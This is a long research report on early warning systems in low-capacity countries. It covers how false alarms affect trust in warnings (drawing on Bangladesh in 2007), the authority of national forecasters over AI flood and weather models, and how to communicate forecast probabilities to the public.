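But the Red Cross chose where to work, so part of the gap may have existed before the training. The two societies that published the study also ran the programme, yet they report that the cyclone affected people equally in both kinds of area. Many respondents believed the warning at once and still did nothing. The study didn't investigate why, but it suggests that people lacked money, shelters that opened early, and knowledge of what to do.

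### After a false tsunami warning

The closest thing to a natural test of whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings took place in Bangladesh in 2007. On 12 September, a large earthquake struck off Sumatra, and Bangladesh's government issued its first tsunami warning. More than a million people left the coast, but no destructive wave came. Two months later, on 15 November, Cyclone Sidr killed 3,406 people.

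For *An Assessment of a Tsunami Warning in South-East Bangladesh*, Tasneem and Chaudhury (2007) surveyed 1,800 households in Cox's Bazar district in November 2007, two months after the warning. Everyone had left home in 70% of households, although officials had told hardly anyone beforehand why evacuation mattered. About 75% of respondents said they would obey the next warning, 22% to 24% said they would wait and watch first, and about 2% said they would stay at home. Only about half of those who had stayed at home in September said they would obey next time.

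People who evacuated in the false alarm spent an average of seven hours in shelters, where hardly anybody had food or anywhere to sleep. About 4% of households came back to find belongings missing, typically worth a month's income. Respondents said that members of their household had stayed behind mainly because they didn't want to abandon their possessions, so each theft gives somebody a reason to stay next time.

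Waiting to see what happens can be fatal in a tsunami. Households took an average of 75 minutes to evacuate, while experts expected a tsunami that began nearby to leave only 20 minutes to escape.

What people say they would do is weak evidence of what they will do. Cyclone Sidr provided evidence of actual behaviour, though on a different stretch of coast. Paul (2008), in *Hazard Warnings and Compliance with Evacuation Orders*, interviewed 257 household heads in 13 villages about three months after the storm. About 78% had heard the warnings, but only 33% of households had sent anyone to shelter. Nearly 19% of those who stayed said they had disbelieved the warning because of the false tsunami alarm.

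Officials and villagers said the same at the time. Shamsul Alam, who ran the Red Crescent's cyclone programme in Barguna district, told Gulf News that far fewer people responded than in September (*Cyclone victims ignored repeated warnings*). *Previous False Alarm Led People to Ignore Cyclone Warning* (Rahman, 2007) quotes a teacher who blamed a longer history of false alarms, saying the government had so often raised its highest danger signal and nothing had followed.

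The 19% in Paul's figures amounts to about 33 households, or 13% of everyone interviewed. If all of them had evacuated, the evacuation rate would have been roughly 46% instead of 33%. The true effect may be smaller, because some of these people also had no shelter nearby and might have stayed anyway, and because people who stayed have a reason to blame the warning after a disaster.

Other causes mattered at least as much. Of those who stayed, 27% said there was no shelter in their area, 20% said it was too far away, and 17% had set out and found it full. Among households within a mile of a shelter, 52% evacuated, compared with 8% of those further away. The evacuation rate after the false alarm was no lower than the 30.5% an earlier study found for the 1991 cyclone.

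Paul tested nine factors, and trust in the warning had the strongest statistical link with evacuation. Only 37% of respondents said they had trusted it. But he asked them after the storm, when people who had evacuated may have remembered more trust than they felt at the time.

The lack of a warning did far more harm in the village of Char Khali. Volunteers there issued no warning before Cyclone Sidr, and nobody used the cyclone shelter at the centre of the village. Sidr killed 74 of the 1,043 residents, or 7%.

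### How long distrust lasts

People can reasonably trust warnings less after a false alarm, and how much less depends on how many warnings they have already experienced. Suppose a family will evacuate if it thinks at least 40% of warnings come true. If it has known ten cyclone warnings, five of them correct, one more false alarm lowers the share from 50% to 45%, and the family will still leave next time. If the warning is of a new kind, the family has only a vague impression of its reliability, equivalent to perhaps two past warnings, one of them correct. One false alarm then lowers the share from 50% to 33%, and the family will stay home next time.

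An early false alarm therefore reduces trust more in a new service than in an established one. Bangladesh's tsunami warning was new in 2007, and machine-learning flood alerts are new in most of the places that now receive them. A new service could reasonably start with a higher alert threshold or cautious wording, and relax either as people gain experience.

The loss doesn't seem to be permanent. In *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing*, 94% of 362 people on the Bangladesh coast said in 2022 that they trusted cyclone warnings, compared with 54% for the 1991 cyclone. Trust rose over three decades that included the false alarm of 2007 and many weaker ones, though better forecasts and more shelters probably explain much of the rise. About 63% had evacuated in the most recent severe storm, so some people who say they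 trust warnings may still stay at home.

In the earlier evacuation example, silence made sense only if a false alarm would do $800,000 of harm to future responses. The Sidr survey allows a rough estimate of that harm. A fall in evacuation from 46% to 33% means 28% fewer evacuees. The evacuation in the example cost $400,000 and avoided a loss of $4 million, so if its net benefit fell in proportion, the next flood would cost about $1 million more. Silence would then be justified only if there was at least about an 80% chance of a real flood before people regained trust in warnings. Few towns face odds that high, although Sidr did arrive within two months.

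Other evidence on repeated false alarms is mostly anecdotal. In *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods*, most interviewees blamed evacuation problems on distrust of the first warning, and said they had seen many false ones. Such interviews show that the complaint is common, but not how many people stay home because of it. GiveDirectly paid families in Mozambique before a forecast flood that never reached them, but no survey appears to have asked whether they would believe the next forecast.

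Research on Bangladesh also suggests that distrust of warnings is only part of why people don't evacuate. Evidence Aid's *Factors that influenced evacuation for cyclones in Bangladesh* summarises a review of 41 articles, which concluded that social and economic circumstances influenced evacuation more than formal warnings did. In *Warning systems as social processes for Bangladesh cyclones*, a survey of 120 households in two villages, people received the warnings and found them credible but made little use of the shelters.

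### The message, the messenger and the phone

A person who says "I don't trust the warning" may doubt the forecast, the official who delivered it or the phone it arrived on. These doubts are easily confused. Before Cyclone Sidr, people who had lost confidence in an earlier tsunami warning ignored the cyclone warning. The same government had issued both, largely over loudspeakers, but a tsunami warning depends on an earthquake's size and location and a cyclone warning on tracking a storm, so a failure of one is no evidence against the other. A foreign company's false flood alert could likewise make people trust their national weather service less on cyclones, especially if they assume that the government sent the alert.

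People who doubt a warning often need more detail, which the cyclone volunteers could not supply in 2007. Paul found that they gave no specific information about the wind, the height of the surge or the damage to expect. The cyclone was forecast to arrive around noon on 14 November, and several people near Bagerhat left the shelters when it did not. It struck the next night. Nobody had told these people how uncertain the forecast time was, so they took a correct warning for a false alarm.

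*Associations between early warning message completeness, reception mode, and protective action* (Eze, Sabela-Rikhotso and Siegmund, 2026) reports a survey of 535 people in four communities in Ethiopia and South Africa. The survey measured how detailed warnings were by asking whether they gave the hazard's timing, location, size, expected impact and probability, and advice on what to do. People who received the warning directly reported more complete messages, and were more likely to act, than those who heard it from someone else.

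This seems to contradict the Bihar trial, in which hearing an alert from a villager helped. The difference is probably that Bihar volunteers have the original alert on a phone and are trained to explain it, while neighbours repeat only the parts they remember. The study also found only an association. People who receive warnings directly may own more phones and radios because they have more money, which would also help them act on a warning.

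People judge a warning they can't check by who gives it. In Bangladesh, 73% of the people who had heard the Cyclone Sidr warnings named announcements by cyclone volunteers as a source. Climate Adaptation Platform's *Community Values Enhance Bangladesh’s Cyclone Preparedness* reports that residents there have more confidence in warnings from familiar people, and that one volunteer found people responded better when he or she knew the households personally. The same summary lists fatigue from false alarms as one reason people don't evacuate, so familiarity doesn't remove the problem.

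*From message to action*, a study by the mobile industry association GSMA, covers text alerts in three cyclone-prone regions of Madagascar. People generally trusted messages that clearly came from BNGRC, the national disaster office, but often still checked with local authorities, the radio or neighbours before acting. GSMA also warns that people pay less attention when they are sent too many alerts.

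There is less evidence about distrust of the technology itself. TechYes' *Google ai flood warnings india bangladesh coverage prediction*, a repost of a 2020 news report, describes a survey by Google and Yale researchers in which some people on the Ganges and Brahmaputra floodplains distrusted technological warnings and preferred to hear from local leaders. That preference fits the first design for Bihar, in which the economists Jagnani and Pande planned to send the alerts to village council heads.

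The Bihar figures don't distinguish between the three kinds of trust. A villager who trusts the alerts completely may have confidence in Google's model, in the volunteer who announces them by loudspeaker, or in both. The researchers could test this by giving every village the same forecast, with volunteers attributing it to a computer model in some villages and to the state government in others.

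### When two warnings disagree

The 2007 earthquake also produced conflicting warnings. Indonesia withdrew its tsunami warning, while Bangladesh kept its warning in force. The earthquake struck at 4.40 p.m. Sri Lankan time, and the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first bulletin 14 minutes later. LIRNEasia's *Reflections on the response to the false tsunami warnings* (2007) reports that the centre and its Japanese counterpart estimated that any tsunami would reach Sri Lanka's southern coast after 8 p.m., but didn't issue a warning as such. Sri Lankan authorities ordered people to evacuate as early as 6 p.m.

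LIRNEasia, a Sri Lankan policy research organisation, argued that officials did not need to order an evacuation so early. The timings weakly support this criticism. If Sri Lankan households needed an hour and a quarter, as Bangladeshi households did, officials could have waited until about 6.45 p.m. for more data, but that would have left no extra time for elderly people or for families who heard the order late.

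In the Pacific, 75% of tsunami warnings are false, according to LIRNEasia's *Assessment of response to Bengkulu earthquake* (2007). These false warnings do little harm because most never reach the public. Officials who receive a doubtful warning can wait for the next sea-level reading before they alert a town. If a company sends alerts straight to phones, nobody outside the company can check them first.

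Direct phone alerts therefore create a new kind of conflict, between the alert and what local officials say. Suppose a phone in Madagascar warns of a flood and its owner, like many people in GSMA's interviews, asks the village authority. If the official has heard nothing from the capital, they will say there is no warning. That sounds like a denial to the owner, although the official may simply not know. The family has then lost time checking and may disregard the alert. None of these surveys appears to cover what people do in this situation, which will become more common as more companies issue their own forecasts.

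Local officials could prevent some of this if they received every alert at the same time as the public, with a short explanation. The Indian Red Cross does something similar. It monitors alerts around the clock from control rooms and has WhatsApp groups for each village council.

### Where the trial and the surveys part

In Malawi, the share of people who heard a warning rose from 73% to 92%. This is a relative increase of 26%, the same as volunteers achieved in the Bihar trial in 2022. The starting shares may have been very different, but in both places trained local people reached families whom other channels had missed, and reached them earlier.

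The two studies found different outcomes. Bihar households with volunteers reported lower medical bills, while Cyclone Freddy affected people in both groups of Malawian communities equally. Both findings may be right for their own settings. A slow river flood gives a family in Bihar time for cheap precautions, such as storing clean water or moving grain and animals. In a cyclone, evacuation may be the only useful response, and that is hard with one evacuation centre for 63 square kilometres, however early the warning comes.

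The methods could also explain the difference in results. Medical spending is a continuous measure that picks up small improvements, while a question about whether the cyclone affected a household may miss them. The random choice of councils in Bihar also makes it more likely that the volunteers caused the difference found there.

The findings conflict most on trust, which rose with more warnings in Bihar but fell after a false one in Bangladesh. Both findings could hold if most of Google's alerts were correct. Jagnani and Pande could check this with data they may already hold. The programme ran through every monsoon season from 2021 to 2025, and Google's model must have warned some villages that then stayed dry. Comparing how those villages and the warned villages that did flood responded to the next alert would measure how a false alarm from a machine-learning system affects people who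 had no other warning.

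## National forecasters and their power to contest a model

When a family in Madagascar asks a village official whether a flood alert on their phone is right, the official can find out only from a forecaster in the capital. That forecaster needs something to check the alert against and the authority to correct it. The WMO wants national services to have the final say on public warnings, but many of them lack the staff, data or legal standing to use it.

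### What it takes to overrule an alert

Suppose a company's model forecasts a flood at a market town, and the duty forecaster doubts it. The forecaster telephones a gauge reader upstream, who reports that the river there is low. The river at that gauge has been high before nine in ten real floods and before two in ten false alarms (these figures are invented). To recalculate the chance of a flood, the forecaster also needs to know how often the model's alerts for this town have proved correct.

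| Past alerts that proved correct | Chance of a flood if the upstream river is low | Chance of a flood if it is high |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | 75% |
| 80% | 33% | 95% |

Once it counts the lives at stake, the district in the earlier example should evacuate if the probability of a flood is at least 10%. So a low river upstream justifies cancelling the evacuation if 40% of past alerts were correct, but not if 80% were. A forecaster with no record of the model's errors in the town can't tell which case applies, however accurate the upstream gauge is.

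Weak services often also lack a working gauge, as in Bangladesh's haor wetlands in 2017. They may have nobody on duty at night to make the phone call, and a flash flood may leave no time for one. Even a forecaster with good evidence may be unable to act on it if the law is unclear about who decides.

The record of past errors is probably the hardest of these to obtain, because the supplier holds most of it. Turkey had its own seismometers in 2023 but couldn't see how many alerts Google had sent. The old record is also a poor guide to a new version of the model. If a town receives four alerts a year, its forecaster needs five years to collect 20, and the supplier may replace the model in that time, as Google did with its river model.

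A national service can collect some of this evidence itself. In a trial by WISER EWSA, a project on short-range forecasting in southern Africa, forecasters in Mozambique, South Africa and Zambia covered 74 episodes of threatening weather. About 120 observers from flood-prone neighbourhoods reported the actual weather through WhatsApp and online forms. The trial averaged about 25 episodes per country, which is too few for a precise estimate of how often warnings are correct. If half of a country's 25 warnings proved correct, the true precision could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

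### One official voice

WMO's principle is that a country's weather and river services should be the "single official and authoritative voice" on warnings for public safety. A single source spares people from losing time working out which of two different warnings to believe, and a public body, unlike a foreign company, answers to a government for its mistakes. According to WMO's summary of a June 2025 meeting with companies and academics (WMO, 2025), private firms can help by passing official warnings on to more people. In the same summary, WMO cautions that an end-to-end AI system, which makes the decision as well as the forecast, may conflict with the principle.

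In October 2025 an extraordinary session of the World Meteorological Congress, WMO's highest decision-making body, turned the principle into rules by adding a section on early warning services to WMO's Technical Regulations (WMO, *Endorsement of Early Warning Services Technical Regulations by the World Meteorological Congress*, 2026). The section sets standards, recommended practices and minimum requirements for national warning services. The Congress also wanted governments to write these services' role into national law (WMO, *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings*, 2025).

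The rules have limited force. According to the WMO (2025) document that presented them to the Congress, they should avoid unnecessary conflicts with national legislation, so a country's existing laws come first. They are also addressed to governments, and a company that sends alerts to phones isn't a member of WMO. A government that wants to stop or supervise such alerts has to pass its own law and enforce it against a company that may have no office in the country.

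Two other resolutions from the session dealt directly with AI. One called on governments, companies and universities to work together on AI for forecasting, and insisted that it complement existing methods. The other ordered a new strategy for bringing AI into WMO's worldwide network of forecasting centres. That resolution recognised that AI systems still face considerable challenges in forecasting local severe weather and river processes, and that developers must overcome these and demonstrate the results before operational use. Automated flood alerts already cover these hazards in many countries.

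WMO's *Artificial intelligence* states that human experts remain responsible for evaluating AI model output and interpreting its uncertainty. This gives forecasters control in a well-staffed service, but in an office that can't check the model it may only determine who is blamed when a forecast is wrong. WMO consulted services in developing countries about trust and authority in AI forecasting in two 90-minute online sessions in June 2026, according to its invitation (WMO, 2026).

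### Alerts that reach the public without a forecaster

Google says it supports official warning authorities. Its services show warnings from authorities in more than 90 countries according to *How governments and organizations are leveraging Google's AI breakthroughs for crisis resilience* (Matias, 2026), and in over 100 according to *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026). Flood Hub's own forecasts cover around 150 countries, so in roughly 50 or more, people can see Google's river forecasts on its services without an official warning to compare them with.

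The best argument for letting companies warn people directly is that theirs may be the only warning, as Google's earthquake alerts were in Venezuela. A government that blocked a useful private alert without offering its own would be putting an agency's status ahead of citizens' safety.

However, warnings from a national service and a company will sometimes conflict. Suppose each warns of 70% of floods, and their errors are independent. For 42% of floods, only one of them will issue a warning, and people may take the other's silence as a sign that no flood is coming.

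If only the national service issued warnings, nobody would hear contradictory ones, and false alarms would fall from 19% to 10% of dry seasons. But 21% of floods would lose their only warning, or 56% if the national service were weaker and caught only 20% of floods. Real errors overlap more than these figures assume, so both losses would be smaller, but far more floods would still lose their only warning where the national service is weak than where it is strong.

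The calculation omits the trust that official warnings can lose after a false private alert. It also omits Harold Tobin's worry that governments will leave the job to Google, and that no one in the country could then check its alerts. Participants in the June 2025 meeting agreed that AI must help small services without undermining their mandate, but did not settle how to ensure this.

A company's model can also reach the public through official forecasters. The US National Hurricane Center used Google's weather model before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025. Matias reports that the model predicted the landfall five days ahead, which enabled Jamaica's weather service to notify the public. This is Google's own account and leaves out what the other models showed, but forecasters in two countries had the chance to question the model before anyone acted on it.

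An aid payment based on a forecast isn't legally a public warning, but people may act on it as if it were. National agencies confirmed the forecast before the UN paid out in Nigeria in 2025, while GiveDirectly reported no such check in Mozambique. WMO's principle doesn't require aid agencies to ask for this confirmation, so whether they do depends on their own rules or on an agreement with the government.

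### Malawi runs its own model

WMO staff argue in training slides that cheap AI models could give weak national centres more autonomy in forecasting, if somebody validates the models. Malawi has tested the idea since 2025.

The pilot brought together Malawi's weather service (DCCMS), the Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway) and ECMWF. MET Norway supplied Bris, an AI weather model that produces a finer forecast for one region within a coarser global one. ECMWF supplied Forecast-in-a-Box, software that forecasters can run in their own office. It fetches data on the current state of the atmosphere, runs the model and turns the output into maps.

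*Bris and Forecast-in-a-Box*, by Østvand, Futsæter and colleagues, describes how the developers trained Bris on 43 years of reconstructed global weather and then on three and a half years of finer data, partly from the Nordic countries' regional model. They then adapted it to cover Malawi. They list refining it with Malawian data as a next step, so Bris has so far learned much of its local detail from a very different climate.

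The AI model produces a ten-day forecast in 19 minutes on a high-end desktop computer. COSMO, the conventional regional model that DCCMS used before, calculates the physics of the atmosphere and needs far more computing power. In March 2025, as Cyclone Jude hit southern Malawi, a power shortage stopped DCCMS from running COSMO, one of its main sources of evidence. A small generator could keep a desktop computer running, though the office would still need an internet connection to fetch the starting data.

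The test results are modest. Mtilatila and Skålin report in *AI for EW4All in Malawi* that in early results Bris was comparable to ECMWF's global models, good in normal conditions and weaker on extremes. Østvand and colleagues reran the forecasts for Cyclone Jude and thought the ensemble version captured the rain better. For heavy rain in December 2025, Bris spread the rain over too wide an area, which can keep the forecast below the alert threshold everywhere. It probably also forecast winds that were too weak. Its temperature forecasts were worse than the team had first believed.

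Two storms are too few to show whether a model is accurate enough for warnings. WMO's *CREWS Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4ALL) Malawi Project* (2026), a factsheet from the project's funders, lists improved accuracy and lead time among the project's outputs. The developers, who are closer to the evidence, ask for more systematic evaluation. MET Norway announced the pilot's completion in *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi* (2025), but the system has run at DCCMS only since February 2026.

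The live system also can't yet give probabilities, because it runs the ensemble version of Bris with only one member. Setting an alert threshold from a cost-loss ratio requires many members. If each member takes as long as the published forecast, 50 would take almost 16 hours on the desktop computer, or about an hour and 40 minutes on the Norwegian cloud server the team also tested. Ten would take a little over three hours on the desktop, which a small service could probably manage once a day.

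DCCMS forecasters have more control over Bris than most small services have over the models they use. They took part in its design from the start through interviews, focus groups and storyboards. They can compare it with their existing forecasts, and they have begun sending criticism to the developers. Abdel-Fattah, Østvand and colleagues sum up the forecasters' view of the technology as a "double-edged sword" in their poster, *Democratizing Weather Forecasting in Least Developed Countries through AI-Based Weather Prediction*, but they don't list the concerns. Neither the poster nor the later slides report how often forecasters rejected or changed a Bris forecast, which would be the best measure of whether they contest it.

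Lucy Mtilatila, who heads DCCMS, and Roar Skålin, her counterpart in Norway, concluded that AI forecasts that need little computing power create a need for regulations and standards to limit the number of sources of warnings. If a desktop computer can produce a national forecast in 19 minutes, many organisations can issue one, and DCCMS will have to explain the differences between them.

DCCMS's own priorities are mostly other things, such as maintaining instruments, managing data and linking forecasts to their impacts. The pilot cost 245,000 Swiss francs. According to DCCMS's *Zanyengo E-Newsletter* (2025), an international fund has approved $3.8 million for Malawi's weather observations, more than ten times the cost of the pilot. Observations also provide the AI model's starting data and a check on its forecasts.

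### What local river records add

WMO and Google ran a second pilot with the river services of Czechia, Nigeria, Uruguay and Vietnam. It tested how much a global flood model improves when it is also trained on a country's own river records, which many services have never published. If local data improve the model, national services have a stronger bargaining position because they hold data the supplier needs.

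Matias reports that adding local flow records significantly improved forecasts in ungauged areas. The July 2026 announcement promised full results within weeks but gave no figures, either overall or by country. The gain could therefore be large enough to add a day of lead time or so small that it can be detected only with a statistical test. A gain in Czechia, which has a well-equipped service, would also be weak evidence of a gain in Nigeria.

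The finding seems to conflict with Google's test of version 2 of its river model, where training on data from far more gauges made no measurable difference in ungauged basins. Both results could be right, because the network may learn little about a river in Nigeria from thousands of extra gauges in well-measured countries but a lot from 20 gauges on neighbouring rivers. *The Effect of Geographical Bias in Streamflow Gauge Distribution* (Nearing, Gauch and Rothenberg, 2026) lends some support to this explanation, estimating that denser gauge networks would improve Google's forecasts most in Africa. This estimate is a model's prediction of its own improvement, so the pilot's country results would be a useful test.

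There is little evidence of what the services themselves thought. *How AI is Creating New Tools for Forecasters and NMHSes* (Graham, 2025), a Google presentation, quotes Nguyen Hoang Minh of Vietnam's forecasting centre praising the Google team's professionalism and collaborative spirit. Google chose the quotation, and it doesn't show whether Vietnamese forecasters found the forecasts better than their own.

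The Czech service went further and tested Google's published code in its own office. Nearing and Cohen report that the forecasts were about as good as those from the service's traditional, locally tuned models. This gives Czechia a cheaper second opinion, but it would be a large improvement for a country with no tuned model, if that country has enough river records and someone to do the work.

WMO is running a separate trial of global flood products, including those from companies and universities, to decide whether they belong in its network of forecasting centres. It planned to present the outcome to its infrastructure commission in 2026. WMO expects the results to include common formats, methods of checking forecasts and feedback from member countries. An agreed method of checking would help small services more than another forecast, because they could compare suppliers without designing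 their own tests.

### MAZU in Djibouti and Ethiopia

China's weather agency donates its MAZU warning platform directly to national weather services. The fullest account of its use in Africa is Xinhua's *China's AI-driven MAZU platform boosts Africa's weather forecasting amid climate change* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, so the article is good evidence of what China installed and when, but weak evidence of how well the platform works.

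Djibouti received a version for cities in July 2025. Chinese experts added a module for the port, where sudden gusts and heavy rain endanger dockworkers. The module forecasts extreme weather in stages up to 24 hours ahead and can send alerts directly to port managers and workers. An upgrade in July 2026 reduced the forecast grid spacing from 9 kilometres to 3 and extended forecasts to three days, updated every six hours.

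In Ethiopia, the Chinese agency installed MAZU at the national meteorological institute and trained its staff. Asaminew Teshome, the institute's deputy director general, told Xinhua that they were only starting to put it into operation. He valued it mainly for combining satellite products with readings from local stations, because Ethiopian institutions do not share data well. He also called the system the first of its kind in Africa, although the same article describes Djibouti's as a year older.

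The head of Djibouti's weather agency praised MAZU's accuracy, but Xinhua gives no count of hits, false alarms or missed events. A 3-kilometre grid can represent a storm in more detail, but the forecast can still put the storm in the wrong place. The official's agency also received the system as a gift from China, and the official was speaking to China's state news agency.

MAZU fits WMO's principle better than a foreign company's phone alert does, because the national service operates it. António Guterres praised it for letting countries issue their own warnings. But forecasters need more than ownership of the platform to contest it. Xinhua doesn't report whether a Djiboutian forecaster approves the port alerts before they go out, or whether staff can change the thresholds or see the record of past forecasts.

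### Do forecasters correct the model or follow it?

The case for keeping forecasters in the warning process assumes that they improve on the models' output. The best measurements of this come from the United States. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) checked two decades of one-day-ahead forecasts of an inch or more of rain. The centre's forecasters beat two American models by 20% to 40% and ECMWF's model by 5% to 15%. For temperature, their larger corrections generally helped most.

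However, forecasters did not beat the best statistical product, which combined several models and corrected their usual errors. This suggests that much of the forecasters' contribution was knowing how each model tends to go wrong. A service can put that knowledge into a formula if it has a good record of past errors. Without that record, it also can't easily pass the knowledge on to new forecasters. The flood study that Eos reported found more lasting value in human judgement.

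People also follow automated advice when they shouldn't. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked volunteers in a simulated flight task to monitor instruments, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Volunteers with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Those without the aid did better in these situations. The volunteers weren't professional forecasters, but their task resembles that of a forecaster working a night shift with a model that is nearly always right.

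The first of these errors is more dangerous for floods. Suppose a forecaster reviews 20 evacuation alerts, 12 of them false, and cancels nine of the false alerts and one real one. Each unnecessary evacuation in the earlier example costs $400,000, so the nine correct cancellations save $3.6 million. Evacuating for the real flood would have cost $400,000 and avoided $4 million in losses, so the one wrong cancellation loses $3.6 million, as much as the other nine saved.

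By the same arithmetic, adding one correct warning that the model missed does as much good as correctly cancelling nine false alarms. Forecasters who can only approve or reject the model's alerts cannot add such a warning, because a missed event produces no alert to review. Adding one requires them to assess the weather and the river independently, which is the work they are most likely to stop doing once a model does it for them.

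Forecasters noticed this danger long before AI models. Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, used the phrase "meteorological cancer" for the tendency of American forecasters to pass on computer output without analysing the weather themselves. He was writing from experience and didn't measure how much skill forecasters lost.

It is unclear how far these results apply to a low-capacity state. The American forecasters had several models, dense measurements and a long record to learn from. Wallace Hogsett of the US National Hurricane Center, whom Graham also quotes, expects a "really powerful partnership" between skilled forecasters and AI, but his centre already has those forecasters. A service in Malawi or Djibouti may have less skill to lose, but its new staff may be more likely never to acquire it, because they start their careers with the model. Its forecasters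 may also be quicker to distrust a foreign model that has obvious faults over their own country. The feedback DCCMS is collecting could help settle this if the forecasters write down their own forecast before they look at Bris.

### When the project ends

The Malawi pilot is due to end in June 2026, according to its factsheet. DCCMS can keep the computer, the software and what its staff have learned. It will still need global weather data every day and eventually a new version of Bris, because an unchanged model would fall behind and the format of its starting data may change. MET Norway has worked with DCCMS since 2019, partly with Norwegian aid money, so continued help is more likely than it would be after a one-year project between institutions with no earlier ties. But the system also depends on Norway's aid budget.

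Google released its flood-forecasting code in June 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anybody use and change the code and doesn't allow Google to withdraw those rights later. If Flood Hub closed, a national service could legally train a similar model on public river data and its own, but it would also need engineers, computers and live weather forecasts from several suppliers. The Czech service has written software that connects the model to a widely used flood-forecasting platform, which will save others some of the work, but a country with three forecasters would probably still lose its forecasts.

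Xinhua gives no terms for MAZU. Teshome says Ethiopian specialists can manage the platform after their training, but it is unclear whether MAZU would keep working without Chinese satellites, models and updates.

The end of a warning service can also go unnoticed. If a system sends a district an average of two alerts a year at random times, it has a 37% chance of sending none in any six months, even when it works perfectly. A district officer who hears nothing from January to June has no reason to suspect a fault. If a data subscription expired or a server bill went unpaid, the silence would look like a quiet season until the next flood.

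At the October 2025 Congress, WMO's call to action asked governments for long-term finance in place of project aid, and for clear mandates and communication authority for national services, according to Down To Earth's *‘No one should die for lack of warning’*. Mandates and authority cost little, and a government can grant them by passing a law. Long-term finance is harder because donors prefer projects with an end date, and Health Policy Watch reported that WMO was cutting staff that same month. A forecasting desk that can question a model at night needs five or six salaries every year, which are much less attractive to fund than a new model.

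## How a warning system should state uncertainty and defer to local judgement

A service with three forecasters can't staff a desk all night, so for much of the week no forecaster is on duty to question an automated flood alert. Designers can partly make up for this by putting enough information in the message for a farmer or district officer to judge it, and by deciding in advance who may stop an alert, how long that person has, and what happens if nobody answers.

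### The chance that water reaches the market steps

Many river forecasts give a single predicted flow, such as 2,400 cubic metres per second. A more useful message gives the chance that the river will cross a local danger level, for example "a 3 in 10 chance that the water will pass the market steps by Thursday".

The main argument for stating probabilities comes from decision theory. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses a forecaster who sends one message to many farmers without knowing their circumstances. It shows mathematically that a calibrated probability leads to better outcomes than a yes-or-no message derived from it. A 30% chance that early rains will fail may be too high for a family that lives entirely off its crop, but acceptable to one with a wage earner.

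Aitken and colleagues also argue that a forecaster should send a forecast only if it beats what recipients already know. Their example is the start of the monsoon around 18°N in India. Historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. A farmer who has seen no monsoon by then can rule out all the earlier dates, which raises the chance to 42%. An AI forecast could therefore beat the historical average and still be worse than the farmer's own judgement.

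On their own, the AI models failed this test at lead times beyond a week, and the raw probabilities from one of them were overconfident. When the models were combined with the historical record, they passed at lead times of up to four weeks in tests covering 2000 to 2024. India's agriculture ministry sent the combined forecasts to 38 million farmers in 2025. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how, before that, the project first chose its AI models by testing how well they predicted the local start of the rains.

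Few flood systems meet this standard. On the third day of high water, a villager already expects more flooding, so a model's forecast of more flooding does not count towards it. The standard is also harder to apply on an ungauged river. Aitken and colleagues had 124 years of Indian rain-gauge data, although their combined model lost little skill when they shortened the record.

### Do people with little schooling understand "30%"?

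For *Communicating complex forecasts*, Budimir, Donovan and colleagues (2020) interviewed people throughout Nepal's flood warning system. National officials were generally unsure that the public could understand probabilities, and one government forecaster advised sharing uncertainty "only if you can convince".

Experiments with farmers are more encouraging. A Tudor Rose publication describes a game in Zimbabwe in which researchers marked a roulette wheel with areas for good rains and drought. Betting on maize paid 5 Zimbabwe dollars for good rains and nothing for drought, while millet paid 3 and 2. Maize is the better bet only if good rains cover more than half the wheel. Farmers changed their bets as the researchers resized the areas, and the researchers concluded that farmers could work with probabilities once they were familiar with them.

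Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, ran an experiment with 1,212 coffee farmers in Karnataka, India. In each round, a farmer saw two forecasts, such as a 60% and a 90% chance of rain, and chose the village where a trader should sell goods. Some goods sold better in dry weather, so always picking the higher number wouldn't work. Farmers made the better choice about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

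Only 41% of these farmers had completed higher secondary school. Even if that group always chose correctly, the rest must have done so at least 78% of the time. But comparing two probabilities is easier than deciding whether a probability justifies moving the cattle. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), a review, also concludes that people without advanced statistical training can use probabilities and make better decisions with them than with yes-or-no forecasts.

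People can misread a probability because of how it is worded. Australian media used to announce that "the probability of exceeding median rainfall is 30%". This means a drier season than usual is likely, because the normal chance is 50%. Coventry and Dalgleish, in *Farmers' accuracy interpreting seasonal climate forecast probability*, found that 29% of 73 farmers took it to mean a wetter one. The confusion came more from "exceeding median" than from the number. A flood warning could avoid such terms by giving the chance that water will reach a landmark, such as the market steps.

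Replacing numbers with words doesn't help much. Budimir and colleagues found that district officials in Nepal were unsure what "low", "medium" and "high" rainfall meant and asked for rough ranges. Their review of earlier research shows that non-experts generally prefer percentages to frequencies such as "3 in 10", but other studies find frequencies easier to understand, so a survey of preferences is a poor way to choose the wording. In health research, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues) found that "1 in X" wording changes how likely a risk feels, but found much weaker evidence that it changes behaviour. A warning service could avoid that format by always using "out of 10".

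Most of the evidence on communicating uncertainty comes from outside low-capacity states. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025), a review of reviews, found that most of the reviews concern health, with a bias towards North America and Europe. A warning service would therefore have to test its own wording aloud. Of 46 Nepali villagers asked about text-message flood warnings, 40% found them very hard to understand, and most would have preferred to hear a warning in person. After interviewing people in Pakistan about flood messages, CLEAR Global (2023) recommended using short, plain phrases and training women, teachers and schoolchildren to pass the messages on.

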